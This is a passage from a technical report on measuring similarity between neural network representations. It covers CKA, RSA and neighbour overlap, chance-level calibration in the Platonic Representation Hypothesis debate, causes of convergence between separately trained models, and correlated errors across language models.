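XᵀY is a grid with one entry for each pairing of a unit in the first model with a unit in the second. Each entry is the sum, over all inputs, of the product of the two units' activities. The bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The CKA score runs from 0 to 1. Scaling all of a model's activities by the same factor leaves it unchanged, as does any rotation (mixing the units' activities in a way that preserves all distances), but stretching some directions more than others changes it.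 The directions in which activity varies most dominate the score, so two models can differ in many weaker features and still score highly.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap finds the k inputs closest to each input, separately in each model, and counts how many appear in both lists:

overlap = (1/n) × Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of input i in model A, and the sum runs over all inputs. A score of 1 means every input has the same k nearest neighbours in both models. The score does not depend on the distances to those neighbours, their order, or how the inputs outside each set are arranged.

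### A calculation by hand

The two XOR networks from the start of the report are small enough to score by hand. For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the hidden units of network A give 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1. Those of network B give 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0. After subtracting the averages, the columns are:

- Network A: (−¾, ¼, ¼, ¼) and (−¼, −¼, −¼, ¾)
- Network B: (−¼, −¼, ¾, −¼) and (−¼, ¾, −¼, −¼)

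The four entries of XᵀY are ¼, ¼, −¼ and −¼, and their squares add up to 0.25. The entries of XᵀX are ¾, ¼, ¼ and ¾, and their squares add up to 1.25. YᵀY has the same entries except that both ¼s are negative, so its squares also add up to 1.25. The CKA is therefore 0.25 / (√1.25 × √1.25) = 0.2.

The score of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, is well below what chance would give. Four inputs allow 24 ways to pair the rows of the two tables. The CKA is 1 in four of these pairings, 0.6 in sixteen, and 0.2 in the remaining four, which include the true pairing. A random pairing therefore scores 0.6 on average.

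| Score | True pairing | Average over all 24 pairings |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (with straight-line distances) | −1 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

All three scores are at their minimum for these two networks. Both networks arrange the four inputs in the same shape, with two inputs at one point and the other two each one unit from it, in perpendicular directions. But network A puts 01 and 10 at the same point and 00 and 11 furthest apart, while network B does the reverse.

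### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Most of the recent argument about these scores concerns *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which suggested that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in training objectives, data and type of data, such as images or text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which people see only the shadows of real things. On this view, images and text are like those shadows, and larger models recover more of the reality behind them.

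Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, measuring similarity by neighbour overlap with k = 10. Models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks were more similar to each other than models that did badly. The sample was less varied than its size suggests, because 49 of the 78 models had the same architecture and training objective and differed only in their training images.

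The second part compared vision models with language models. The two kinds of model cannot take the same input, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. A vision model processed each image, a language model processed its caption, and the two results were treated as a matched pair. Nobody knew in advance which layers should correspond, so the researchers scored every pair of layers, one from each model, and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better also had more neighbours in common with the vision models.

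The highest overlap was about 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. They also tried CKA, but found only a very weak trend, even between models that handled the same kind of data. They considered CKA too strict for their purpose because it also depends on the distance between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

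### How width raises the score

Gröger and colleagues showed that two features of model size can raise a similarity score without any increase in real similarity. The first is width. Suppose that X and Y are unrelated, and that every entry in both is an independent random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Such data are called isotropic Gaussian, because they vary equally in every direction. One might expect a CKA near 0, but a short calculation gives a different answer:

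1. XᵀY has d² entries. Each is a sum of products of unrelated numbers, so it is zero on average, but its square averages n − 1. The numerator of the CKA is therefore about d²(n−1).
2. XᵀX has d entries on its diagonal, each a sum of squares. The square of such an entry averages (n−1)(n+1).
3. The other d(d−1) entries of XᵀX behave like those of XᵀY, with squares that average n − 1.
4. Adding the last two contributions gives d(n−1)(n+1) + d(d−1)(n−1), which simplifies to d(n−1)(n+d). YᵀY has the same total, so this is also the denominator.
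5. Dividing d²(n−1) by d(n−1)(n+d) leaves d/(n+d).

For d = 4,096 and n = 1,024, the result is 4,096/5,120 = 0.8. This is a ratio of averages, but with this much data the average ratio is almost the same. Two unrelated layers of width 768 would score about 0.43 on the same number of inputs. Someone who compared small models and then large ones could therefore see the score nearly double even if the representations were unrelated.

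This happens because random points in a space with thousands of dimensions are all about equally far from one another. Both tables then have nearly the same featureless arrangement of inputs, which raises their CKA score. Using more inputs lowers the score. With 100,000 inputs, the same layers of width 4,096 would score about 0.04.

Trained models do not produce pure noise, and their activity usually varies much more in some directions than in others. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA over all random pairings of two tables:

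average CKA = √(P_A × P_B) / (n−1)

P is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions in a representation. It equals the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the representation's independent directions. For each XOR network P is 1.8, and 1.8/3 gives the 0.6 found by counting. If two layers of width 4,096 each have a participation ratio of only 50, the chance level on 1,024 inputs is about 0.05 rather than 0.8. The chance level must therefore be calculated for each pair of layers.

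Width also distorts the score when the similarity is real. Gröger and colleagues considered two representations that share a signal but also contain independent noise, so their true CKA is well below 1. They proved that if the number of inputs stays fixed while the width grows, the measured CKA approaches 1 regardless of the true value.

Neighbour overlap is much less vulnerable. If two representations are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in the first model has a probability of k/(n−1) of also being among its k neighbours in the second. The expected overlap is therefore k/(n−1), regardless of width. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is about 0.01. Some researchers now report the chance level alongside their results. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026), which compares models on astronomical data, gives a chance level of 0.0031 for k = 10 and 3,277 objects. RSA has a chance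 level of zero, because random pairing is equally likely to match any distance in one model with any distance in the other.

### How searching many layers raises the score

The second effect comes from depth. Taking the highest score among many layer pairs favours pairs that score well by luck, and deeper models offer more pairs. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. If the chance scores roughly follow a bell curve, the best of 144 should average at most 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,024 at most 3.7. Neighbouring layers usually have similar activity, so the real gain is smaller. The two effects combine because deeper models tend to be wider.

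By a rough calculation, neither effect can explain the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, the standard deviation of the chance overlap is about 0.001, assuming the inputs are independent. Even the best of 1,024 layer pairs would then reach only about 0.013.

### Calibration by shuffling

Formulas for the chance level depend on assumptions about the data, so Gröger and colleagues estimate it directly for each pair of models:

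1. Compute the similarity score in the normal way. If the reported result is the best of many layer pairs, compute that best score.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's table, so that an image of a bridge might now go with a caption about a frog. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Repeat the whole calculation on the shuffled data, including the search for the best layer pair.
4. Do this at least 200 times, and find the threshold that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
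5. Set the calibrated score to 0 if the real score is below the threshold. Otherwise, divide its distance above the threshold by the distance from the threshold to 1.

For example, a raw CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.81 becomes 0.04/0.19, or about 0.21. A raw neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.013 becomes 0.15, so calibration barely changes it. Shuffling leaves each model's geometry intact and removes only the link between the two models. In tests on random data, the calibrated scores stayed at zero whatever the width or depth.

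The method depends on the rows being interchangeable. If 1,000 video frames come from ten videos, frames from the same video will be close together in almost any model, so shuffling all the frames freely makes the estimated chance level too low. The shuffling has to preserve the groups.

Shuffling shows how similar two models would look if their representations were unrelated. But any two models that process the same photographs may separate dark scenes from bright ones, whatever else they have learned. Significance estimates in protein structure search had a similar problem, because random arrangements of atoms were a poor stand-in for unrelated proteins. Gröger and colleagues tested random networks that processed the same random inputs, and the calibrated CKA stayed at zero. But those inputs, unlike photographs and captions, had no natural groups for both networks to pick up.

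### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison between vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images, using 204 pairs of models. They calculated the correlation between each score and the language model's ability, before and after calibration.

| Score | Correlation with ability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
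| Unbiased CKA, a version corrected by formula | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in neighbour overlap was almost unchanged, while the trends in CKA and the other global scores largely disappeared. Pairs of video and language models showed the same pattern. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that responds mainly to the distances between nearby inputs, which showed no alignment after calibration. The models agreed to some extent on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are.

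They therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student. It holds that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods rather than on one overall geometry. The original hypothesis implies this one, since identical geometries have identical neighbourhoods, but different geometries can have identical neighbourhoods too.

Global similarity no longer grew with ability, but all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure. Most had a p-value of about 0.002, the smallest that 500 shuffles can give, which means that no shuffled score matched the real one.

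### Larger collections and finer distinctions

The surviving result also has a weakness, because how "local" a neighbourhood is depends on the number of inputs. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection. If the collection contains only a few pictures of cars, those pictures will be neighbours in both models because nothing else is closer.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection. With 1,024 items, the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA had a neighbour overlap of 0.135 for k = 10. With 15 million items, the overlap fell to 0.008, or fewer than one shared neighbour in a hundred. That is still far above the chance level, which is below one in a million. In the larger collection, the closest match for a picture of a car might be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the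 same make of car in the language model. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers' filter had missed.

Pairs of models that handled the same kind of data kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in large collections, so collection size alone does not explain the drop. When k was set to 1% of the collection's size, the overlap between vision and language models also stayed stable as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently. They suggest that the neighbourhoods that survived Gröger and colleagues' calibration also reflected coarse structure.

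Richer captions did not remove the difference. Koepke and colleagues described images of everyday objects in up to 500 words, but agreement between vision and language models stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. By then, CKA had reached 83–92% of its value for pairs of vision models, while RSA had reached only 51–58%. CKA depends mainly on a few dominant directions, whereas RSA depends on how all the pairwise distances rank, so this gap is consistent with the models sharing only coarse structure.

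The original trend did not continue in newer language models on four tests of reasoning and knowledge. On those tests, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment with DINOv2 worse than guessing the newer models' average. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction. These comparisons kept the vision models fixed, so better vision models might still raise the alignment.

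*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) takes pairs of inputs that two models both treat as close and measures how well the models agree on the distance between them. With a loose tolerance, larger vision models generally showed stronger alignment after calibration. As the tolerance tightened, both the alignment and the trend with size weakened, and at the strictest tolerances the alignment was close to zero.

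### Putting the criteria in order

These studies seem to contradict one another, but much of the conflict arises because they use different standards of agreement. Shi and colleagues arrange the standards by strictness. A simplified version, from strictest to loosest, is:

1. All distances between inputs are the same in both models.
2. All distances are the same after multiplying one model's distances by a constant. A linear CKA of exactly 1 requires this.
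3. All distances are in the same order, which an RSA of 1 requires.
4. Seen from each input, the other inputs are in the same order of distance.
5. Each input has the same k nearest neighbours.

Perfect agreement on any item guarantees perfect agreement on the items below it, but not on those above. Imperfect agreement carries no such guarantee, so a CKA of 0.9 does not ensure a high neighbour overlap. The Platonic hypothesis, in its idealized form, concerns the first item, but its main evidence concerns the last.

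Vision and language models disagree about the order of distances as well as their sizes, so uneven stretching of the distances can't by itself explain how a good neighbour overlap can occur with a poor CKA. Shi and colleagues tested this in 136 pairs of models. They first fitted a straight line relating the two sets of squared distances, then allowed any curve that never falls, which would account for stretching that preserves the order. The curve typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy.

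Shi and colleagues' experiments also support part of Koepke and colleagues' result. As a collection of captioned images grew from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap between language models with the same design but different random starting weights hardly changed. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to scale, because a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances as the collection becomes denser. On that account, scores from the small and large collections measure similarity over different distances, so the result from the large one does not show that the result from the small one was wrong.

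Their most important objection concerns the calibration of CKA. When the reported score is the best of many layer pairs, the pair with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, and it may not be the pair with the best real match. If that chance level rises faster with model size than the real score does, calibration can remove or even reverse a trend. In the table below, +1 means the score always rises with language-model size, and −1 means it always falls.

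| Family of language models | Trend in CKA before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their evidence is limited for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, whose trends each rest on only three model sizes.

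The two groups report different results for the formula-corrected version of CKA, even though its chance level is zero for every pair of layers. Shi and colleagues found that calibration shifted its trend by no more than 0.06 in any family, whereas Gröger and colleagues found that the trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Their calculations also differed, since Shi and colleagues measured the trend against model size within each family, while Gröger and colleagues measured it against ability across all families.

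The way the data are prepared can even reverse the result. Huh and colleagues capped unusually large activity values before scaling each pattern to the same length. With capping, similarity between BLOOMZ models halfway through their layers rose with model size, with a trend of 0.70 in CKA and 0.84 in neighbour overlap after subtracting the chance level. When Shi and colleagues scaled the patterns without capping them, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. A claim that models grow more alike with size therefore needs support from several scores and several ways of preparing the data. The claim that a given pair is related at all is much more secure.

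### A relation is not an origin

Calibration tests only the hypothesis that two representations are unrelated, so rejecting it doesn't show how they are related. The test will usually reject that hypothesis whether one model inherited its weights from the other or the two started from separate random weights and converged.

We can use the 204 pairs to estimate the likelihood ratio for one kind of shared origin, inherited weights. The vision model and language model in each pair share no inherited weights, yet every pair passed the test. A fine-tuned copy compared with its parent would almost certainly pass too, so the ratio is close to 1, however small the p-value. A p-value of 0.002 is strong evidence against chance, but it does not favour copying over convergence.

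Testing whether one model derives from another requires a different null baseline, namely the scores between independently trained models of the same kind. Koepke and colleagues compared six language models on how they order descriptions of objects within the same category, and found RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98 between models from different families. A score of 0.95 between a suspected copy and its supposed source would therefore be unremarkable on this test, even though it is far above the shuffled baseline.

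If the baseline pairs had less training data in common than the suspected pair, some of the excess similarity may come from the data. A fair baseline would use models with similar architecture and training data but separate random starting weights.

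## Why separately trained models come to resemble one another

Two models that inherited no weights from a common source can still become similar. They may have similar designs or have been trained on similar data or for similar tasks, or training may tend to favour the same solutions. Each cause would produce a different pattern of resemblance, so researchers can test for it by changing one part of training. The smallest change is to use different random starting weights.

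### Networks that differ only in their random start

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made the first systematic comparison of this kind in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image-recognition networks with the same layout and data but different random starting weights. All four classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the test images correctly. They then matched each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another network whose activity correlated with it most closely. In the first layer, the correlations between matched units ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Some features seem to appear in every run, while others appear in one network but not in another.

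Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of a small network to sort pictures into ten categories. They measured the distances between each copy's activity patterns for 1,000 test images, much as in RSA. In the last layer, two copies shared on average only 44% of the variance in these distances. When Mehrer and colleagues compared only the average position of each category, the figure was 88%. The copies therefore placed the categories in similar positions relative to one another but arranged the pictures within each category differently. Training on entirely separate pictures of the same categories produced differences of about the same size.

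Language models differ in a similar way. They read text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared five copies of a small model at each of five sizes, measuring how much the copies' next-token predictions differed during training. Early on, all the copies learned how common each token is, and their predictions became much more alike. When they began to use the surrounding text, their predictions diverged sharply. The larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest never did. All of them improved at prediction throughout training, so models can approach the true statistics of a text while becoming less like one another. On rare tokens, the copies' predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start.

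### Statistics of the training data

Huh and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why data alone could make models alike. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

For example, suppose "ski" appears in 1% of passages and "December" in 2%. If the words occurred independently, both would appear in 0.02% of passages. If they actually appear together in 0.1%, the ratio is 5 and the PMI is log 5.

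Huh and colleagues show that some models trained to recognize which observations occur together learn representations in which the similarity of two items equals their pointwise mutual information (PMI), apart from a constant. If photographs and sentences were both complete records of the same events, the PMI values would be the same in both, and image models and text models would learn the same geometry. Real photographs and sentences leave things out, so the argument predicts resemblance only in what both capture. A belief in freedom of speech, for instance, is hard to photograph. Colours, however, have roughly the same arrangement whether it is derived from how often they occur together in images or in text.

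The calendar gives a more precise prediction. In Wikipedia, how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied what this does to embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words. They proved that if co-occurrence depends only on the gap between months, the main directions of variation in simple word embeddings are sine and cosine waves. Apart from a scaling factor, month number t gets the coordinates

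(cos(2πt/12), sin(2πt/12))

The twelve months form evenly spaced points on a circle. Years do not repeat in a cycle, so they form an open curve. Large language models also show both shapes, although the proof does not cover these models.

The circle survived when Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the seasons, and a handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, though number words were not. Removing the resemblance would require breaking the link between the months and everything seasonal.

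Two models could therefore both have the circle without sharing a single training sentence. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists other regularities that recur across separate datasets, such as the way word frequencies fall off in many languages. Shared training data causally links two models' histories, but shared statistics need not, so a resemblance that comes from such statistics is poor evidence that two models were trained on the same files.

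### Periodic number embeddings

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, separated several causes of a single resemblance, in how language models represent numbers. Llama 3, a family of language models, has one token for each number from 0 to 999. Fu and colleagues took the embedding e(n) of each number n and computed its Fourier spectrum, which splits a sequence into waves and measures the strength of each:

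F(ν) = (1/√N) × Σ e(n) × exp(−2πiνn)

Here N is 1,000, the sum runs over all the numbers, and a wave of frequency ν repeats every 1/ν numbers. The squared length of F(ν) is the power at that frequency. If a pattern in the embeddings repeats every ten numbers, its contributions add up at ν = 1/10 and produce a spike in power there.

Every language model examined had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, and so did older word embeddings. The same spikes appeared in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often than others. A spike in a model may therefore reflect only these frequencies.

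A more useful property is whether one can read off a number's remainder after division by T. For T = 10, the remainder is the last digit. Fu and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the embedding's entries for each possible remainder and picks the largest. They scored it by

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

so guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 100%.

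Fu and colleagues proved that spikes at period T are necessary but not sufficient for a probe to separate numbers by their remainder after division by T. If we average the embeddings of the numbers that share each remainder, the variance among these averages equals the power at period T and its harmonics (the frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on), divided by N. When that power is zero, the averages are identical, and fitting the probe gives it no direction in which to separate the groups. Even when the averages differ, the embeddings within each group may be so spread out that the groups overlap.

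An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose each embedding is a single value, +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. At period 2, the signal adds up over all 1,000 numbers and contributes a power of 1,000, while the noise contributes only about 100 at any frequency. The spike is therefore about eleven times as high as its surroundings. But a probe has to classify each number separately, with noise ten times as large as the signal, so it would be right only about 54% of the time.

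Fu and colleagues found a case of this when they trained several models of different design on the same ten billion tokens of web text. For the last digit, κ was 85% in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and 78% in Gated DeltaNet, a newer alternative. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, had more power at period 10 than the transformer, yet its κ was near zero. Its periodic signal lay in directions where the embeddings also varied a lot for other reasons. Cutting the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, raised κ to 39% for the last digit and to 85% for telling odd from even, so this one feature of the architecture accounts for much of the difference.

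They also kept the transformer fixed and changed its training text, or how much of the text it could use at once.

| Change to training | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77% |
| The model sees 64 tokens at a time | 72% |
| No two numbers can interact | 45% |
| The model sees two tokens at a time | 41% |
| Runs of numbers come from other documents | 29% |
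| Each number is a random draw with the original frequencies | About 0% |

The spikes were nearly identical after every change, because each change at least roughly preserved the overall frequencies of the numbers. The remainders depended on other signals: the words around a number, the other numbers nearby, and the length of the context. Removing any one of these made the probe less accurate, but only the random draws reduced it to chance. A direct test of the frequency explanation would use a text in which every number is equally common, which should also remove the spikes.

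Models with readable remainders also seem to learn arithmetic faster. When Fu and colleagues trained two of these models further on addition, the one first trained on the original text improved much faster than the one first trained on random draws. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of the remainders, because random draws also remove everything else a text can teach about numbers.

Fu and colleagues call this convergent evolution and compare it to the separate evolution of eyes in vertebrates and cephalopods such as squid. The comparison fits the weights well, because these models did not inherit them from one another. It fits the data less well, because the models in the controlled experiments were all trained on the same text, which gives them a shared origin if common training data counts as one.

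### Arithmetic, tokenizers and number bases

Models can acquire readable remainders without any ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on nothing but addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits each number into blocks of three digits. Each block of the answer is then

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

For example, if the last blocks are 456 and 700, the sum is 1,156, so the model has to write 156 and carry 1. It has to work with remainders after division by 1,000, which also determine the remainders for 2, 5 and 10. All the models trained this way had almost perfectly readable remainders for those three numbers, under both of the optimizers Fu and colleagues tried. (An optimizer is the rule that turns errors into changes of weights.)

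When no number or sum exceeded 999, each fit in a single token and no sum had to wrap around. The spectra then varied with the optimizer and random initialization, and the probes performed close to chance. On the same six-digit addition problems, three-digit tokens produced the usual spikes and remainders, but six-digit tokens produced neither.

The number base had a similar effect. In models trained on addition in base 15, probes could recover the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes failed. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because a remainder for 10 splits into remainders for 2 and 5, and one for 15 into remainders for 3 and 5, while one for 16 doesn't split this way.

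Any inference from similarities between finished models should account for the different ways those similarities can arise. A model trained on web text and one trained only on sums can both have embeddings that reveal a number's last digit. Their data and tasks differed, but both used decimal notation.

### Broad training and the features that recur

Huh and colleagues extend this kind of argument to tasks in general. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, so models trained on many tasks have fewer ways to differ. If so, models trained narrowly should resemble one another much less. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) also treats the diversity of tasks as the main driver. Huh and colleagues thought energy limits might push specialised systems towards shortcuts of their own, whereas the later article argues that these limits could strip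 out irrelevant activity and bring models closer together.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for features that recur across 162 vision models. They recorded each model's activity for 22,248 pictures of objects and computed how similarly the model treated every pair of pictures. They then broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions per model, with a weight for every picture on each dimension. One dimension might have high weights for animals, another for red things. They matched dimensions between every pair of models and scored each dimension by how well it recurred in the other models, after subtracting the level expected by chance.

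The scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54, with untrained networks near the bottom of that range. Repeated analyses of the same model agreed at about 0.84. Human raters could find no common theme in 78% of the least widespread dimensions, compared with 4% of the most widespread. Most of the widespread dimensions grouped pictures by the kind of object they showed. But the dimensions found in only one model contributed just as much to that model's overall pattern of similarities, so the models share only part of what they represent.

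Narrowly trained networks had lower scores. Mahner and colleagues examined 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different visual task, such as removing noise or recognizing objects. The average scores for different kinds of task ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all the models. A network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while similar networks trained on varied objects scored just over 0.1. These scores measure resemblance to the whole collection, so the narrow networks may still have resembled one another.

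Differences in architecture had no significant effect among 64 models trained on the same classification task. Some other comparisons, such as one of three training objectives across only nine models, were too small to rule out a sizeable effect. But neither a model's size nor its image-classification accuracy was reliably related to its score. This fits poorly with another of Huh and colleagues' proposals, that bigger models should converge because they are more likely to reach the best solution.

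Mahner and colleagues suspect that the shared dimensions reflect the visual world itself, because models with more of them better predicted activity in monkeys' visual cortex and people's similarity judgements. The choice of models and pictures may also have contributed, since the pictures showed everyday objects and people built the models for tasks they find useful. Huh and colleagues raise a similar concern about the whole field, in which researchers often aim for human-like performance and favour designs that suit the available hardware.

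### A preference for simple solutions

Data and tasks can determine what function a model learns without determining its internal representations. The two XOR networks from the start of the report gave the same outputs with different hidden activity. *An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* argues that with enough data, sufficiently large models must learn the same function and so arrive at aligned representations. Getting from the same function to aligned representations requires a further cause, one that leads training to the same representation among the many that would work.

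Neural networks tend to find simple fits to their data even when complicated ones would do as well. Huh and colleagues propose that this tendency makes separately trained models resemble one another, and they expect it to be stronger in bigger models. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) worked out a related effect exactly for networks whose layers only multiply and add.

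The smallest version has one hidden unit, which multiplies the input by a weight w₁, and an output unit, which multiplies the result by w₂. If the right answer is six times the input, any two weights whose product is 6 will give it, such as 1 and 6 or 2 and 3. Training normally uses small random samples of noisy data and takes steps of limited size. On average, this adds a penalty for large gradients, where the gradient is the list of numbers that determines how far each weight moves in a step. In this network the penalty is proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 37 for the weights 1 and 6, 13 for 2 and 3, and lowest, at 12, when both weights equal √6.

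In a network with many units, the same penalty determines how strongly the hidden layers represent each feature relative to the others, which fixes the geometry of those layers. Ziyin and Chuang proved that two such networks end up with the same representation in every layer, apart from rotation and overall scale, even if they differ in width and depth and receive the data in different forms. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which contains the original theorem, adds that the result does not depend on the starting weights.

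Without the penalty, all the solutions would be equally good, and the random start could determine which one a network reached. The theorem also fails if the networks' remaining errors depend on the input, as they normally would. Mehrer and colleagues found that real networks keep some trace of their random start, so the theorem describes an idealized tendency. That tendency was clearly too weak in the case of Fu and colleagues' three-digit sums, where the random start affected the outcome even though the models had the same architecture and the same problems.

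### Models as witnesses

Training two models from separate random weights makes only the errors caused by those weights independent. The models can still share errors that come from their training text. Suppose that an encyclopedia gives the wrong date for a battle and hundreds of websites copy it. Two companies then train models on text from the web, and both models give the wrong date. Their agreement is good evidence of what the web contains, but it adds little to the evidence that the date is correct.

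Agreement among models can be much stronger evidence when their errors are independent than when they share a source. Suppose that each model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is right. A "yes" from one model multiplies the odds that the answer is "yes" by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Ten "yes" answers multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, which is more than a million, if the models' errors are independent, but by only 4 if all ten models reproduce what one source contains.

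Real models fall in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes grow more similar as models improve, and that using a different architecture may not prevent this.

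Common data is a plausible cause of these shared mistakes, but neither result proves it, since a badly worded question could cause the same mistake in models trained on entirely different texts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It lists overlapping web text as the first possible explanation, along with similar fine-tuning and architecture.

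Those correlations are weaker evidence of a common cause than they appear, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any information. The correlation expected without a common cause is therefore well above zero, and only the excess over that baseline could come from shared data or another common cause.

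## Matching representations or outputs with different mechanisms behind them

Knowing why two models resemble each other doesn't settle whether they compute their answers in the same way. Even models with identical hidden activity can compute different functions. In XOR network A, one hidden unit detects whether at least one input is 1, the other detects whether both are, and the output unit subtracts the second value from the first. If the output unit instead copied the first value, the network would compute OR, and if it copied the second, AND. The hidden activity is the same in all three cases, so any score that compares hidden layers would show a perfect match.

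Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that function and representation can come apart in both directions in two-layer linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Such a network computes

y = W₂W₁x

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and W₁x is the hidden activity. For any invertible table Q, one can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output stays the same because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, but the hidden activity becomes QW₁x, which may have a very different geometry. For a task that places items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found weights that solve it perfectly while the hidden activity for the items forms the shape of an elephant.

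These solutions are not equally robust. A network can copy a number by multiplying it by 10 in a hidden unit and then by 0.1 in an output unit. If both weights are subject to random errors of the same typical size, the average squared error in the output is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 100.01 here but only 2 when both weights are 1. Braun and colleagues showed that in networks built to withstand errors in their weights, the training data fully determine how similar the representations of any two inputs are. The data don't fully determine these similarities in networks built only to withstand noise in the inputs or to do well on new data.

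### Confounds in the test images

Two systems can also look alike because of the inputs chosen to compare them. The systems may respond to different features that happen to vary together in those inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) call this the mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

Their simplest example uses inputs with two coordinates. One system's similarities depend on the straight-line distance between inputs, and the other's on the angle between them as seen from the origin. If the inputs cluster around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the clusters are 9.9 units and about 76° apart, so both systems separate them and the two geometries correlate strongly. If the same two systems receive inputs clustered around (1, 1) and (8, 8), the clusters are still 9.9 units apart but lie in the same direction from the origin. Only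 the distance-based system separates them clearly, and the correlation is low.

Dujmović and colleagues then produced the effect in image-recognition networks:

1. They trained a network called VGG-16 to sort photographs into ten categories, and measured how far apart it placed the categories.
2. They searched for ten positions in the image, one per category, whose distances from one another closely followed the network's distances (a rank correlation above 0.9).
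3. They added a single pixel at the matching position to every training image, and trained another VGG-16 on the marked images.
4. They compared the two networks with RSA, on marked and unmarked images.

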